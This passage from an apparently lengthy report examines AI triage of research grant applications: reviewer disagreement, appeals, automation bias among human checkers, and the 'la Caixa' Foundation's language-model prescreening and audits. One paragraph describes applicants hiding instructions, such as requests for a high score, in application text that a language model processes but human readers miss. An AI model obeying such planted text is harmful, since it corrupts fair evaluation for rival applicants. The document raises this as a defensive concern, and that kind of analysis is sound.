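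Funders nevertheless use these numbers as measures of quality. The European Research Council's agency aims to keep requests below 1.3% of proposals, a target it missed in 2023. The European Research Executive Agency, which handles other parts of Horizon Europe, aims to keep successful complaints below 0.5%. In its companion study of that agency, Technopolis Group (2026) found rates between 0.23% and 0.46% and took them as a sign of high satisfaction with the quality, fairness and transparency of evaluation.

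In the same study's survey, however, only 57% of unsuccessful applicants agreed that the evaluation had been clear and transparent, and 42 comments complained of thin or inconsistent reports. Among unsuccessful applicants, 30% did not find the review procedure clear or the information about it easy to find. A low number of successful complaints could therefore reflect good evaluation, poor information about the procedure, or applicants who expect to lose. In interviews about the European Research Council, applicants and their institutions gave low odds of success as a reason not to appeal. An agency with a target for reducing its complaint rate could meet it by making the appeals procedure harder to find.

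The percentages probably refer to all proposals evaluated. If so, the Research Executive Agency accepts roughly 30 to 55 complaints a year, at least in part, which is many more per proposal than the European Research Council accepts. The rise in the latest figures came from postdoctoral fellowship applicants who scored just below the threshold for applying again or receiving the Seal of Excellence, a quality label for good proposals that the EU could not fund. Applicants evidently contest a few points when a fixed cutoff makes those points matter, and an AI triage threshold would create the same incentive.

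Formal records also leave out the pressure that well-connected applicants apply outside the appeals process. A 1980s article in The Scientist describes a California group that lost a competition for NSF money. Members of the state's congressional delegation tried to persuade NSF to reconsider, and the General Accounting Office investigated claims that included plagiarism and age discrimination by reviewers. The group never used the formal appeals process, which the article called one of the best-kept secrets in science.

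### Remedies when the money is gone

If the council agrees with an appeal, NIH usually has the original application reviewed again in a later round, without changes or new material. According to NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, the new reviewers see neither the original summary statement nor the appeal letter. This keeps the first group's opinion from influencing them, but it also means they aren't told about that group's mistake.

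Instead of appealing, the chemist could revise her application, answer the reviewers' criticisms and submit it to a later round. NIH will not review that resubmission while her appeal is pending. Resubmitting gets an improved application reviewed at about the same time as an appeal would get the original reviewed again. Unless NIH has barred or penalised resubmission, most sensible applicants will revise, even if they are certain that the first review was wrong. NIAID notes that most appeals end with applicants having to resubmit anyway.

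NSF can reverse a rejection directly, but it may consider the available money and the programme's priorities when it does, and it will not promise an award even when an applicant has proved an error. Research Ireland also considers budgets and priorities when it decides an appeal. An official who knows that the budget is spent has a reason to conclude that the error was harmless, so it would be better to decide first whether there was an error and only then what the funder can afford to do about it. The applicant would at least get an honest answer, and the funder would learn about the fault.

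The most direct solution is to reserve some money for successful appeals. NSF reverses fewer than two decisions a year, so funding every reversal in full would add very little to the 11,877 awards it made in 2016. In a system like the hypothetical one described earlier, where appeals recover an average of 1.5 wrongly rejected applications, a reserve of two grants would be enough about four times in five. It would cost 2% of the budget in a call with 100 awards, and the funder could spend any unused money on the next applications in the ranking.

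A shared fault would quickly exhaust such a reserve. If the funder reopened 20 wrong rejections and all 20 deserved awards, it would need extra money equal to a fifth of its budget. It could pay for the late awards out of next year's money, but that would leave less for next year's applicants because of a mistake in an earlier round. It could instead enter the 20 applications in the next round without triage. That protects everyone else's awards, but the applicants lose a year and may fail against new competitors. A mixture seems fairest, with late awards for the strongest cases and a guaranteed full review for the rest.

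The timetable limits these choices too. If everyone uses all the time allowed, a case that goes through both stages takes 225 days at NSF and 120 at Research Ireland. At the European Research Executive Agency, the average time from application to signed grant was 211 days in 2024. A procedure this slow can't return an application to a competition that is still running. For rejections at triage, the funder would need a much shorter procedure, perhaps a week to object and a week to answer, while the expert reviews are under way.

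### NIH's plan to withhold scores

Even a good appeal procedure is of limited use to applicants who cannot tell how close they came to being funded. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), published in August, proposed to stop releasing the final scores of the agency's peer-review panels. Reviewers would still score applications from 1 to 9 and NIH would still average the scores, but applicants would learn only whether their application was "most competitive" (the top 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) or "not discussed". They would still receive the written critiques and individual reviewers' marks on each criterion. NIH took comments until 13 October.

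Suppose the chemist's application is ranked at the 27th percentile, counting from the top, after a reviewer overlooks her pilot data. Today she can see that she narrowly missed the top quarter and argue that even a small correction would matter. Under the proposal, she would know only that she was between the 26th and 50th percentiles. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, objects that this band groups near misses with applications that need fundamental redesign.

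NIH would also withhold the score from its own staff and advisory councils, which could harm appeals more. A council may reject an appeal despite a proven factual error if it thinks the error was unlikely to change the outcome. Under the proposal, the council would have to judge this without knowing how close the outcome had been. The critiques and criterion marks would help, but they come from the assigned reviewers and don't show how the whole panel voted.

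NIH (2025) announced in November of that year that its institutes no longer rely on paylines, the score cutoffs for funding in many competitions. Applicants could use a payline to show that a corrected score would have won them a grant, but NIH can now always answer that it weighed other things. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* also reduces the share of applications that panels discuss in most meetings from about half to 30–35%, and replaces the narrative summary of each discussion with a sentence on how far the panel agreed and a few bullet points.

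NIH has a reasonable argument for the change. Its scores distinguish imperfectly between applications, and staff may read too much into small differences. An appeal over two percentile points could easily be about noise. Broad categories would also match the practice of NSF and other US funders. A borderline applicant may therefore lose less than it seems, because a precise score would have given her a false sense of what she deserved.

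Even imprecise scores can show that an agency regularly favours lower-scoring applications on one subject over higher-scoring ones on another. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) warned NIH that without full scores, applicants, Congress and the public would find it harder to tell when funding departs substantially from peer review. Marcum adds that programme staff might build their own undocumented rankings from the critiques, and applicants would struggle to challenge a ranking they did not know existed.

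The same loss would make an AI system's errors harder to find. If software wrongly steered NIH away from applications containing certain words, the affected applicants could currently pool their scores and compare them with those of funded projects. With only categories, a rejected application in the top 1% would look the same as one at the 25th percentile. Marcum wants NIH to publish full scores for every application, which would let outsiders make that comparison without waiting for an appeal.

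## Experiments on reviewers, human checkers and appeals

Publishing full scores, as Marcum wants, would help outsiders find errors only if the scores were reasonably stable. To test this, researchers have given the same work to different experts, who disagree so often that it is hard to define a wrong rejection, let alone prove one.

### How far expert reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH peer review with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They simulated the process because records of real reviews are not available for study, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. The reviewers showed no agreement about quality in either their scores or their written critiques. They also converted criticisms into scores differently,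 so two reviewers who listed the same number of weaknesses could give quite different scores.

Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers, 0.67 within panels after discussion, and −0.05 between panels. A unanimous rejection by the chemist's panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would have rejected her too.

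Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, raise a good objection to the 2018 result. All the applications in the study eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing strong applications with each other, and random variation in scores can hide small differences in quality. To show this, they took 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each and calculated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It was 0.37 across all 72, but estimates for the top group alone were low and sometimes zero. Reviewers can evidently tell good applications from bad ones to some extent, but it is less clear whether they can rank the good ones, as a funder with little money needs them to do.

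Records from real competitions support this. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, drawn from a set of almost 135,000. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the typical three to five reviews per application raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Habitually harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a funder could not solve the problem by removing a few strict reviewers.

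Some funders get more consistent results. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of EU fellowship applications, but most scores were high, and reviewers who give similar scores can still rank applications differently. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomised trial by Australia's medical research council in which using two independent panels made fellowship decisions more reliable. Funders can also have applicants review one another. *Applicants as reviewers* describes a foundation that did this and obtained nearly ten reviews per proposal, which is within the range needed, based on the Norwegian figures.

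The clearest experiments on final decisions come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. The decisions counted, and the 2021 committees did not know about the experiment, so they had reason to work as usual. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

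| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Two committees that accepted papers at random would have disagreed on 35% of the 2021 papers. The real committees did better, but not by a wide margin. Many of their disagreements were close calls, and the disagreement rate fell to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement. On 24 papers, however, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Grant reviewers may agree even less, because they have to predict whether a project will succeed, while conference papers describe finished work.

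### What a wrong rejection can mean

A rejection that broke the funder's rules is wrong even when experts disagree about the application. For other rejections, the funder's own full review could often have gone either way, depending on the panel. It therefore makes more sense to call a rejection wrong if most panels the funder might have convened would have funded the application.

Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, calculated how many wrong funding decisions result from random error in human reviews. Their model gives each application a true quality and adds random error to each review. The funder ranks applications by average score and funds the top group. The error rates depend only on the reliability of the average score and the share of applications funded. In an illustration based on 2,076 NIH applications, with 18% funded, a single-review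 reliability of 0.34 and about 2.8 reviews each, the funder would reject 40% of the applications that belonged in the top 18% by true quality. These would make up about 8.7% of all rejections.

These figures hold only if reviewers are noisy but not biased. If they all undervalue the same kind of project, the true error rate is higher. But most of the errors in the model fall close to the funding line, where choosing the wrong application does the least harm.

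Noise on this scale complicates random audits. The earlier audit example assumed that reviewers never approve an application that deserved rejection. Suppose instead that they approve 10% of such applications by chance. If five of 100 sampled rejections were wrong and reviewers recognised 60% of those, they would find three. They would also approve 9.5 of the other 95 on average. The funder would see 12 or 13 apparent errors, about three-quarters of them noise. If a second, independent group then reviewed those cases with the same accuracy, about three would remain, and roughly two of them would be real.

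A funder that wants to know whether AI makes more mistakes than people should send some human rejections for a second review, as well as the AI's, and compare the results. At NeurIPS, a second committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the first had rejected. If reviewers wanted to fund 15% of the applications that an AI system had rejected, this would therefore not show that the system was worse than a committee.

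Experts agree more about weak work, which makes errors at triage easier to identify. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of that gap comes from the scale, because "not fundable" covered a much wider range of scores. Similarly, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later and found that scores correlated significantly with citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Triage therefore has a fairly firm standard to meet if it removes only the clearly weak applications, but not if it removes half of a strong field.

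### Language models as grant reviewers

Experiments on AI reviewers usually judge them against these same human scores. In the UK study, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B did best of the six models. The others were three smaller versions of Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. Gemma's score, averaged over ten runs with varied prompts, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score and 0.17 with the average panel score. Given two applications, it would pick the one the reviewers preferred 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

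The comparison put the models at some disadvantage. They received only two sections of each application, and the panellists had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own marks, which probably helped the panellists agree with one another.

Noise in human reviews also limits how well any model can score on such a test. Under standard measurement theory, if two reviewers correlate at 0.24 because both are tracking the same underlying quality, a model that measured this quality perfectly would correlate with a single reviewer at √0.24, or about 0.49. Gemma averaged 0.19, so it has plenty of room to improve. But even a perfect model would often disagree with individual experts, and a rejected applicant could usually find one who disagreed with its assessment.

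In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) ran a similar test on 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. According to Thelwall and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B's correlation with the experts was 0.33 with only titles and summaries, and 0.24 with the full text. The sample is too small to show that the full text worsened the model's performance, but there is no sign that it helped.

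Agreement with experts does not show whether a model can identify a particular problem. To test that ability, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted flaws in six computer-science applications to the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. They prepared 42 kinds of flaw, such as an inflated budget, a missing team member or an unexplained acronym. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, reviewed the altered versions and identified 21.2% of the flaws overall.

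| Type of planted flaw | Share identified |
|---|---|
| Poor fit with the funding call | 41% |
| Budget | 33% |
| Timetable | 21% |
| Expected impact | 15% |
| Team's competence | 10% |
| Clarity | 6% |

The researchers introduced the poor fit by changing the call and leaving the application alone, so the first figure may partly reflect the model's familiarity with how such calls normally read. The model detected 29% of the flaws when it reviewed one group of sections at a time, but only 17% when it reviewed the whole application at once. It also detected only 17% when it wrote reviews in five different roles and then ranked and combined them. Thorne and colleagues give no human detection rate for the same flaws, so a tired expert might have missed most of them too.

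Unstable scores threaten the applicant more than missed flaws, which usually help her. In the same experiment, scores varied a lot between runs. Their reliability was 0.14 for whole applications, 0.11 for the five roles and 0.50 for grouped sections. Repeated scores for the same whole application had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on a six-point scale. Near a triage threshold, the chemist's rejection could depend on which run the funder used. If an appeal authority ran the model again and she passed, this would prove only that the score was unstable.

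By the standard formula, averaging ten runs would raise a reliability of 0.14 to 10 × 0.14 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.14), or about 0.62. But averaging removes only random variation. If the model undervalues unconventional projects every time, the average will too, and it will look more trustworthy than a single run. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two human committees that both chose papers by counting references would agree with each other and still be wrong. They suggest that some variation between committees may be useful, because it can stop one type of paper from being rejected everywhere.

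*SAGE* (2026) warns that a plausible score may rest on an arithmetic error or on evidence that belongs to another criterion. It proposes a system that divides a grant review into 228 small judgements and links them to evidence in the application, so that an expert can reject a claim or revise a score. With a record like this, the chemist would have a statement of fact to correct in an appeal.

Applicants may also try to manipulate the model with hidden instructions, such as a request for a high score, in text that a human reader is unlikely to see but a language model still processes. Thorne and colleagues did not test for this, and Thelwall and colleagues could hardly have detected the danger, because the 2023 applicants were writing for human reviewers. High agreement on old applications would therefore not show that a model is safe to use once applicants know about it. Appeals are a poor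 defence because the rivals who lose out cannot see the manipulated file, so the funder has to check submissions for hidden text before the model processes them.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the strongest commercial systems of late 2026, which are far more capable in general than the small models in the UK experiments. The low detection rates and unstable scores are probably the findings that apply least to the newer systems. Agreement with reviewers may have improved less. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier research suggesting that models of this size did nearly as well as larger ones, such as ChatGPT, at evaluating academic work. To protect confidentiality, UKRI let Thelwall and colleagues process the applications only in a secure environment without internet access. A funder that applies the same rule to its own decisions may have to use a small model, in which case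 the old results are still quite relevant.

### Whether checkers catch a machine's mistakes

A funder can ask a person to check each rejection before it takes effect. How much this helps depends on whether the person would notice a mistake.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged answers with access to an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. The studies tested different ways of supporting these people and found it hard to help them meaningfully. A triage checker is in much the same position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and a checker who sees "reject" before opening the chemist's application may read it looking for reasons to reject.

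Earlier experiments found similar problems in other fields. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 1999 study of a flying task, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was there. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. The dermatologists are the closer parallel to grant reviewers because they were experts working in their own field, and their expertise evidently did not make them immune.

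It also matters that checkers rarely encounter mistakes. In the earlier example, an AI system rejected 500 applications, 25 of them wrongly. A checker who approved all 500 rejections without reading the applications would be right 95% of the time. Suppose she would recognise 60% of the wrong rejections if she worked alone, but only 20% after seeing the system's recommendation. She would then rescue five applications instead of 15. The funder could not tell this from its records, because a low override rate, at "la Caixa" or anywhere else, could result from either an accurate system or a checker who defers to it.

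Checkers may also defer to the AI selectively. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites research on "selective adherence", in which people follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches their existing beliefs about a group. In grant triage, a checker might re-examine the surprising rejection of an application from a famous university but uphold an equally mistaken rejection of one from a little-known college. The human check would then make the process less fair, even though every override was correct.

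Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has argued that rules requiring human oversight often fail for reasons like these. He says people cannot do the checking the rules assign to them, and the false reassurance the rules give makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. On automation bias, the EU's AI Act requires only that providers of high-risk systems enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Awareness does little to help a checker who has two minutes per application and sees the recommendation first.

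Green's argument is convincing against a bare requirement that a person approve each decision, but less so against oversight that the funder has designed around known weaknesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and of screen design second. For a funder, this would mean giving checkers enough time and the authority to disagree. The funder could also hide the system's recommendation until checkers had recorded their own view, or mix in some applications that the system had passed, so that checkers could not assume every file was weak. These steps are plausible, but the funder would need to test whether they worked.

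### Whether appeals change outcomes or only perceptions

If checkers miss a mistake, the applicant may still be able to appeal. In a 2023 experiment on appeals, Mireia Yurrita and others measured how fair people thought a decision process was, but not whether its decisions improved. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the experiment found that being able to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did.

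This result is awkward for a funder that hopes to reassure applicants by promising a human in the loop. Applicants may still deserve to have a person read their objections, whether or not this makes them rate the process more highly. But the result shows a risk in judging an appeals process by surveys, because a funder could introduce an appeal that never succeeds and still see its fairness ratings rise, at least until applicants learned the success rate.

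In a separate paper, *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that researchers too often study explanations in isolation and should ask how they relate to people's right to contest decisions. She proposes explanations that also cover why an organisation built and adopted the system. The chemist might then learn why the funder decided to reject half of all applications at triage, which could be a better target for a complaint than her own score.

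NeurIPS offers some indirect evidence about outcomes because authors can answer their reviews before the final decision. In 2021 they had a week to reply, and the reviewers then discussed the papers. If the replies had cleared up many misunderstandings, the two committees' scores should have become more similar, but the correlation between them rose only from 0.575 before the replies to 0.586 at the end. The chance to respond did little to make the decisions more consistent, though individual authors may still have corrected real mistakes. Every author could reply, so there was no comparison group.

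The same experiment suggests that people persist when they think they have a chance. After seeing the first reviews, authors whose papers had one committee withdrew them at a rate 45% higher than authors whose papers had two. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the second group withdrew less often because they had two chances of acceptance. That fits with the European Research Council applicants who gave low odds of success as a reason not to appeal.

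### A real panel under deadline

Laboratory tasks are short and usually have a right answer, whereas a triage checker may read hundreds of applications over several weeks and never find out which of her decisions were mistaken. Her habits could change in either direction during that time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool but later drifted back to their old habits, a change that an afternoon's experiment would have missed.

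Time pressure is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and more generous, and their writers were less confident. The experiment was too small to show whether late reviews made the committees less consistent. A reviewer with five overdue reports has much more reason to accept a ready-made score than a laboratory volunteer with no other work waiting. But she may also care more about her reputation and the applicants' careers, so laboratory studies may overstate or understate automation bias.

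Most real funding decisions also involve a group. In the mock NIH panels, which used no AI system, members of the same panel moved closer to agreement after discussion, but different panels reached different answers. If every panel received the same AI score beforehand, the panels might agree more with one another only because they had started from the same number. A funder could easily mistake this for an improvement in peer review. An applicant who was granted a new panel on appeal would also face the same score again unless the funder removed it from her file.

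## Finding wrong rejections: the "la Caixa" Foundation's AI screening

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has used an AI system to sort applications to its yearly biomedical competition since the 2023 round. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe how the system works and how it performed in a trial and in its first live round. They work for the foundation and its two technology suppliers, so they are well informed but not independent. Their account is candid and reports a mistake that no complaint would have revealed.

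The competition funds research in Spain and Portugal, with grants of up to €500,000 for one institution or €1 million for a consortium. About one application in 20 succeeds, so most applicants the AI system flags would have lost anyway, which makes the few wrong rejections hard to find.

### How the screening works

The system consists of three language models designed for biomedical text. The developers trained them on the full texts of past applications and peer reviewers' scores, which ranged from 1 to 8. Each model learned to sort applications into three classes. In 2023, the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 and the top class covered scores above 6.19. The models do not receive applicants' personal details or the names of their institutions. They only classify text, although Science|Business described the system as generative AI.

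The system flags an application only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In the 2022 trial, 216 applications were flagged by at least one model, but only 116 by all three. Their agreement is limited evidence, because two of the three are versions of the same model and all three were trained on the same past scores, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

Two people who have served on the programme's earlier selection committees, and know what kind of project usually wins, then read each flagged application. If either has a reasonable doubt about the flag, the application goes to full peer review with the rest; otherwise, the foundation rejects it. The AI system is therefore advisory, although the two readers check its recommendations only quickly.

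Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025, a rejected applicant receives an email and cannot appeal. The rules provide for evaluation reports only for applicants who pass this stage.

### A trial in which every application had full review

Before relying on the system, the foundation tested it in a shadow run, using it on live applications without letting its output affect the outcome. All 546 eligible applications in the 2022 round went through normal peer review. Meanwhile, the checkers read the 216 that at least one model had flagged, plus 13 that the system had passed, and decided which they would have rejected.

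The checkers restored 30 of the 116 applications that all three models had flagged. None of the 30 reached the interview stage in the real competition. But one of the other 86, which the AI system and both checkers would have rejected, won a grant, a wrong-rejection rate of 1.2%.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that this project's description differed greatly from those that normally succeed, and that its peer reviewers had mixed opinions because its impact seemed too local. Another panel might well have turned it down. It still counts as a wrong rejection here because the funder chose to fund it after its own full review.

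In the other mistake, two checkers rejected one of the 13 applications that the AI system had passed, and that project also won a grant. They knew that the batch included some applications the system had not flagged. A quick reading evidently produces errors of its own, so a human check can add errors as well as remove them.

### The evaluators' doubts

After the round ended, the foundation showed the checkers these results at a workshop. The checkers asked what criteria the models applied. The foundation replied that there were none, because the models only look for statistical similarities between a new application and earlier ones. The models may therefore flag an unusually innovative proposal that isn't weak, and the foundation told the checkers that recognising its value was their job.

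This division of labour is poorly suited to a call that invites "unconventional approaches to health problems", because the system is prone to flag some of the projects the foundation hopes to attract. In the trial, the checkers failed to rescue one such project. They asked for guidelines that put much more emphasis on this danger, and that seems the minimum the foundation should provide.

The checkers also worried about automation bias and discussed whether the foundation should hide the flags from them. The foundation argued against this because checkers who couldn't see a flag couldn't judge whether there was reasonable doubt about it, and would need to review each application in full. It also pointed out that wrongly restoring a weak application does much less harm than wrongly rejecting a good one, so checkers should restore an application whenever they are unsure.

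The point about costs holds for the foundation, but a checker bears neither cost, so the costs may not affect how carefully she reads. As a compromise, the foundation could mix in some applications that the system had passed, as in the 2022 trial. This would add only a few quick readings and show how often checkers reject applications that later do well.

The training data also raised doubts, because the same fairly small group of reviewers had scored applications year after year. The models might have learned those reviewers' tastes, or a prejudice against applicants with a different mother tongue. Before the trial, the foundation had checked past evaluations for bias, including by gender and geography, and found no evidence that the selection process had systematically introduced any. It was also trying to use a more varied group of reviewers, but accepted that the models would pick up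 any unconscious bias in the reviewers' scores.

Finally, many evaluators doubted that the system saved enough work to be worthwhile. Some proposed a lottery among the applications that passed the initial screening, which they thought would be cheap and fair. The foundation replied that any reduction in reviewers' work was useful and that larger programmes might benefit more. It rejected the lottery because about 30% of the applications reaching peer review were still immature, and because interviews often change the ranking. In 2020, applications moved an average of nearly four places out of 12 between peer review and the final panels.

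The 2025 figures partly support the doubts about whether the screening saves work. Rejecting 76 applications saved at least 228 full reviews, since each application would have needed three or more. But two people had to read each of the 122 flagged applications, which added 244 quick readings. The screening therefore saves much time only if a quick reading takes much less time than a full review, and the saving shrinks as checkers read more carefully.

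### What happened to the restored applications

The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025) records 714 applications, of which 76 were rejected at triage and 638 went to specialist review. The foundation funded 34 projects, or 5.3% of those reviewed. According to Briefly, the system had flagged 122 applications and the checkers restored 46 (38%) of them. The foundation's *Results of the Call* (2026) records 800 applications and 78 rejections at triage. Another applicant withdrew after being flagged, and 32 of the 721 reviewed projects won grants. The table covers four of the five rounds from 2022 to 2026.

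| Round | Applications | Flagged | Restored by checkers | Rejected at triage | Restored applications that won grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (shadow run) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26%) | 86, on paper only | 0 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 | 0 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 | Not given |
| 2026 | 800 | Not given | Not given | 78 | Not given |

An override rate of 38% shows that the checkers are not approving every flag out of habit, but each checker may disagree with the system less often than that. One doubt is enough to restore an application, so two checkers working independently would reach 38% if each doubted about one flag in five.

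The rate also doesn't show that they restore the right applications. None of the 65 they restored in 2022 and 2023 won a grant, and only one reached the interviews. The one flagged application that won was among those they had rejected. That single case could be bad luck, but there is still no evidence that the human check has saved a project that went on to win funding. The foundation could probably settle the question for 2025 in an afternoon by looking up the 46 restored applications in its records.

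The same figures suggest that the AI system can identify applications with poor prospects, at least by the standards of the reviewers whose scores it learned from. In 2022 and 2023, 151 flagged applications had a full review, either because they were in the shadow run or because the checkers restored them. One of them won a grant. At the usual success rate of about one in 20, seven or eight would have won.

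### What a random audit would add

The 76 applications rejected in 2025 never had a full review, so their wrong-rejection rate is unknown. The 2022 result is a useful guide, but the foundation has retrained its models since then, and one error in 86 is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The 95% upper limit is 5.4%, meaning that a true rate of 5.4% would have a 5% chance of producing one or no errors in 86 applications.

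If the foundation had reviewed all 76 and found none worth funding, the 95% upper confidence limit on the system's long-run rate of wrong rejections would still be about 4%. At a rate of r, the chance of finding none in 76 is (1 − r)⁷⁶, which falls to 5% when r is about 3.9%.

| Long-run rate of wrong rejections | Chance of finding none among 76 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 47% |
| 2% | 22% |
| 4% | 4.5% |
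| 5.3% (same as the funding rate for reviewed applications) | 1.6% |

Finding no wrong rejections would therefore be good evidence that the rejected applications were weaker than those that went to review. It could not rule out an error rate of 2%, which would mean losing one or two fundable projects a year. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the foundation would need to review 299 rejections, about four years' worth, without finding an error. These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every fundable project, so the real uncertainty is greater.

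Reviewing all 76 rejections would cancel the saving in peer review. A random sample of 20 would be more practical, as it would need about 60 reviews, adding 3% to the 1,914 or more that the foundation's experts carried out in 2025. But if only one of the 76 rejections was wrong, the sample would have just a 26% chance of including it.

The foundation could learn much more from 20 applications by checking their peer-review scores than by waiting for one to win a grant, which is rare. The system flags an application because it predicts a low score, and the audit would show whether that prediction was right. If 18 of the 20 scored below the threshold for the bottom class, the foundation could be fairly confident in the system. If half scored well above the threshold, the system would have a serious problem even if none of the applications reached the interviews.

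The foundation could choose the sample before peer review starts and send those applications to ordinary reviewers, without telling them which applications were in the sample. Any that scored well enough would go on to the interviews. This would correct the errors the audit found before the foundation had promised the money to anyone else.

### Comparing rejection rates between groups

A funder can also look for errors by comparing how often triage rejects different groups of applicants. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend checking whether the system flags a disproportionate share of applications led by women. The foundation does not publish flags by gender, but its results include how many applications entered and passed triage.

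| Round | Women's applications that did not pass triage | Men's applications that did not pass triage |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 38 of 316 (12.0%) | 37 of 395 (9.4%) |
| 2026 | 39 of 351 (11.1%) | 38 of 442 (8.6%) |
| Both | 77 of 667 (11.5%) | 75 of 837 (9.0%) |

The 2026 figures may include the applicant who withdrew. Women did worse in both years, but with numbers this small, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the underlying rates were equal. This evidence is too weak to show discrimination, but it justifies a closer look. The gap might come from the models, the checkers or the applications themselves, so the foundation could start by comparing flags with final rejections. It could also audit rejected applications. If those led by women scored higher on full review than those led by men, the triage was probably holding women to a stricter standard.

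Rejection rates by field changed between 2025 and 2026. Cardiovascular and metabolic research had the highest rate in 2025, at 14.0%, and the lowest in 2026, at 7.4%. The rate for infectious diseases rose from 9.7% to 13.3%. Chance could easily produce variation of this size. A real blind spot in the models would be more likely to affect the same field year after year, so it is worth combining several rounds before drawing conclusions.

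Published percentages also need checking. The 2025 results list success rates of 4.7% for women and 5.0% for men, but the counts beside them (8 winners among 316 women and 26 among 395 men) give 2.5% and 6.6%. Most of that gap arose after triage, when people made the decisions. But the models are trained on human scores, so the foundation should check those scores for a similar gap before training on them.

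### Watching for drift

A system that worked well in 2022 may become less accurate as applications gradually change. This drift is a particular risk for models that judge new texts by their resemblance to old ones. Times Higher Education reports that several funders have banned generative AI in applications because of the surge in AI-assisted bids. Where applicants use it, weak proposals may start to read like strong ones, and a good proposal in plain or clumsy English may stand out more.

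The "la Caixa" system flagged 21% of applications in 2022 and 17% in 2025. Applications may have improved, or better writing may have hidden their weaknesses. The foundation's own adjustments could also explain the drop, since it retrains the models every year and may alter the score thresholds slightly.

The foundation could separate these causes by keeping a fixed set of old applications out of the training data and running every new version of the system on them. Any change in the flags would then come from the models, because the texts would be the same. The set should include the project that won a grant in 2022 despite its flag. If a new version still flagged that project, the foundation would know that the old weakness remained, though the version would not necessarily be faulty.

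The override rate can be another warning sign. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues want checkers to be able to report when they have to restore a disproportionate number of applications. The rate has risen from 26% to 38% since 2022, although the first figure comes from a trial in which the checkers' decisions had no effect. Without a threshold agreed in advance, it is hard to tell when such a rise should prompt an investigation.

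Retraining can also make errors permanent. Applications that fail at triage never receive a peer-review score, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect future training data to include them as examples of the bottom class. The next version would then learn from wrongly rejected projects to reject similar ones. The researchers rely on human experts to curate these data, but those experts have no full reviews to guide them. Audited applications would have peer-review scores, which the foundation could use to correct the training data as well as to count errors.

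### Running altered applications

A funder can find some errors by changing an application slightly and running it through the system again. The simplest test is to rerun the application unchanged, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say should produce the same output.

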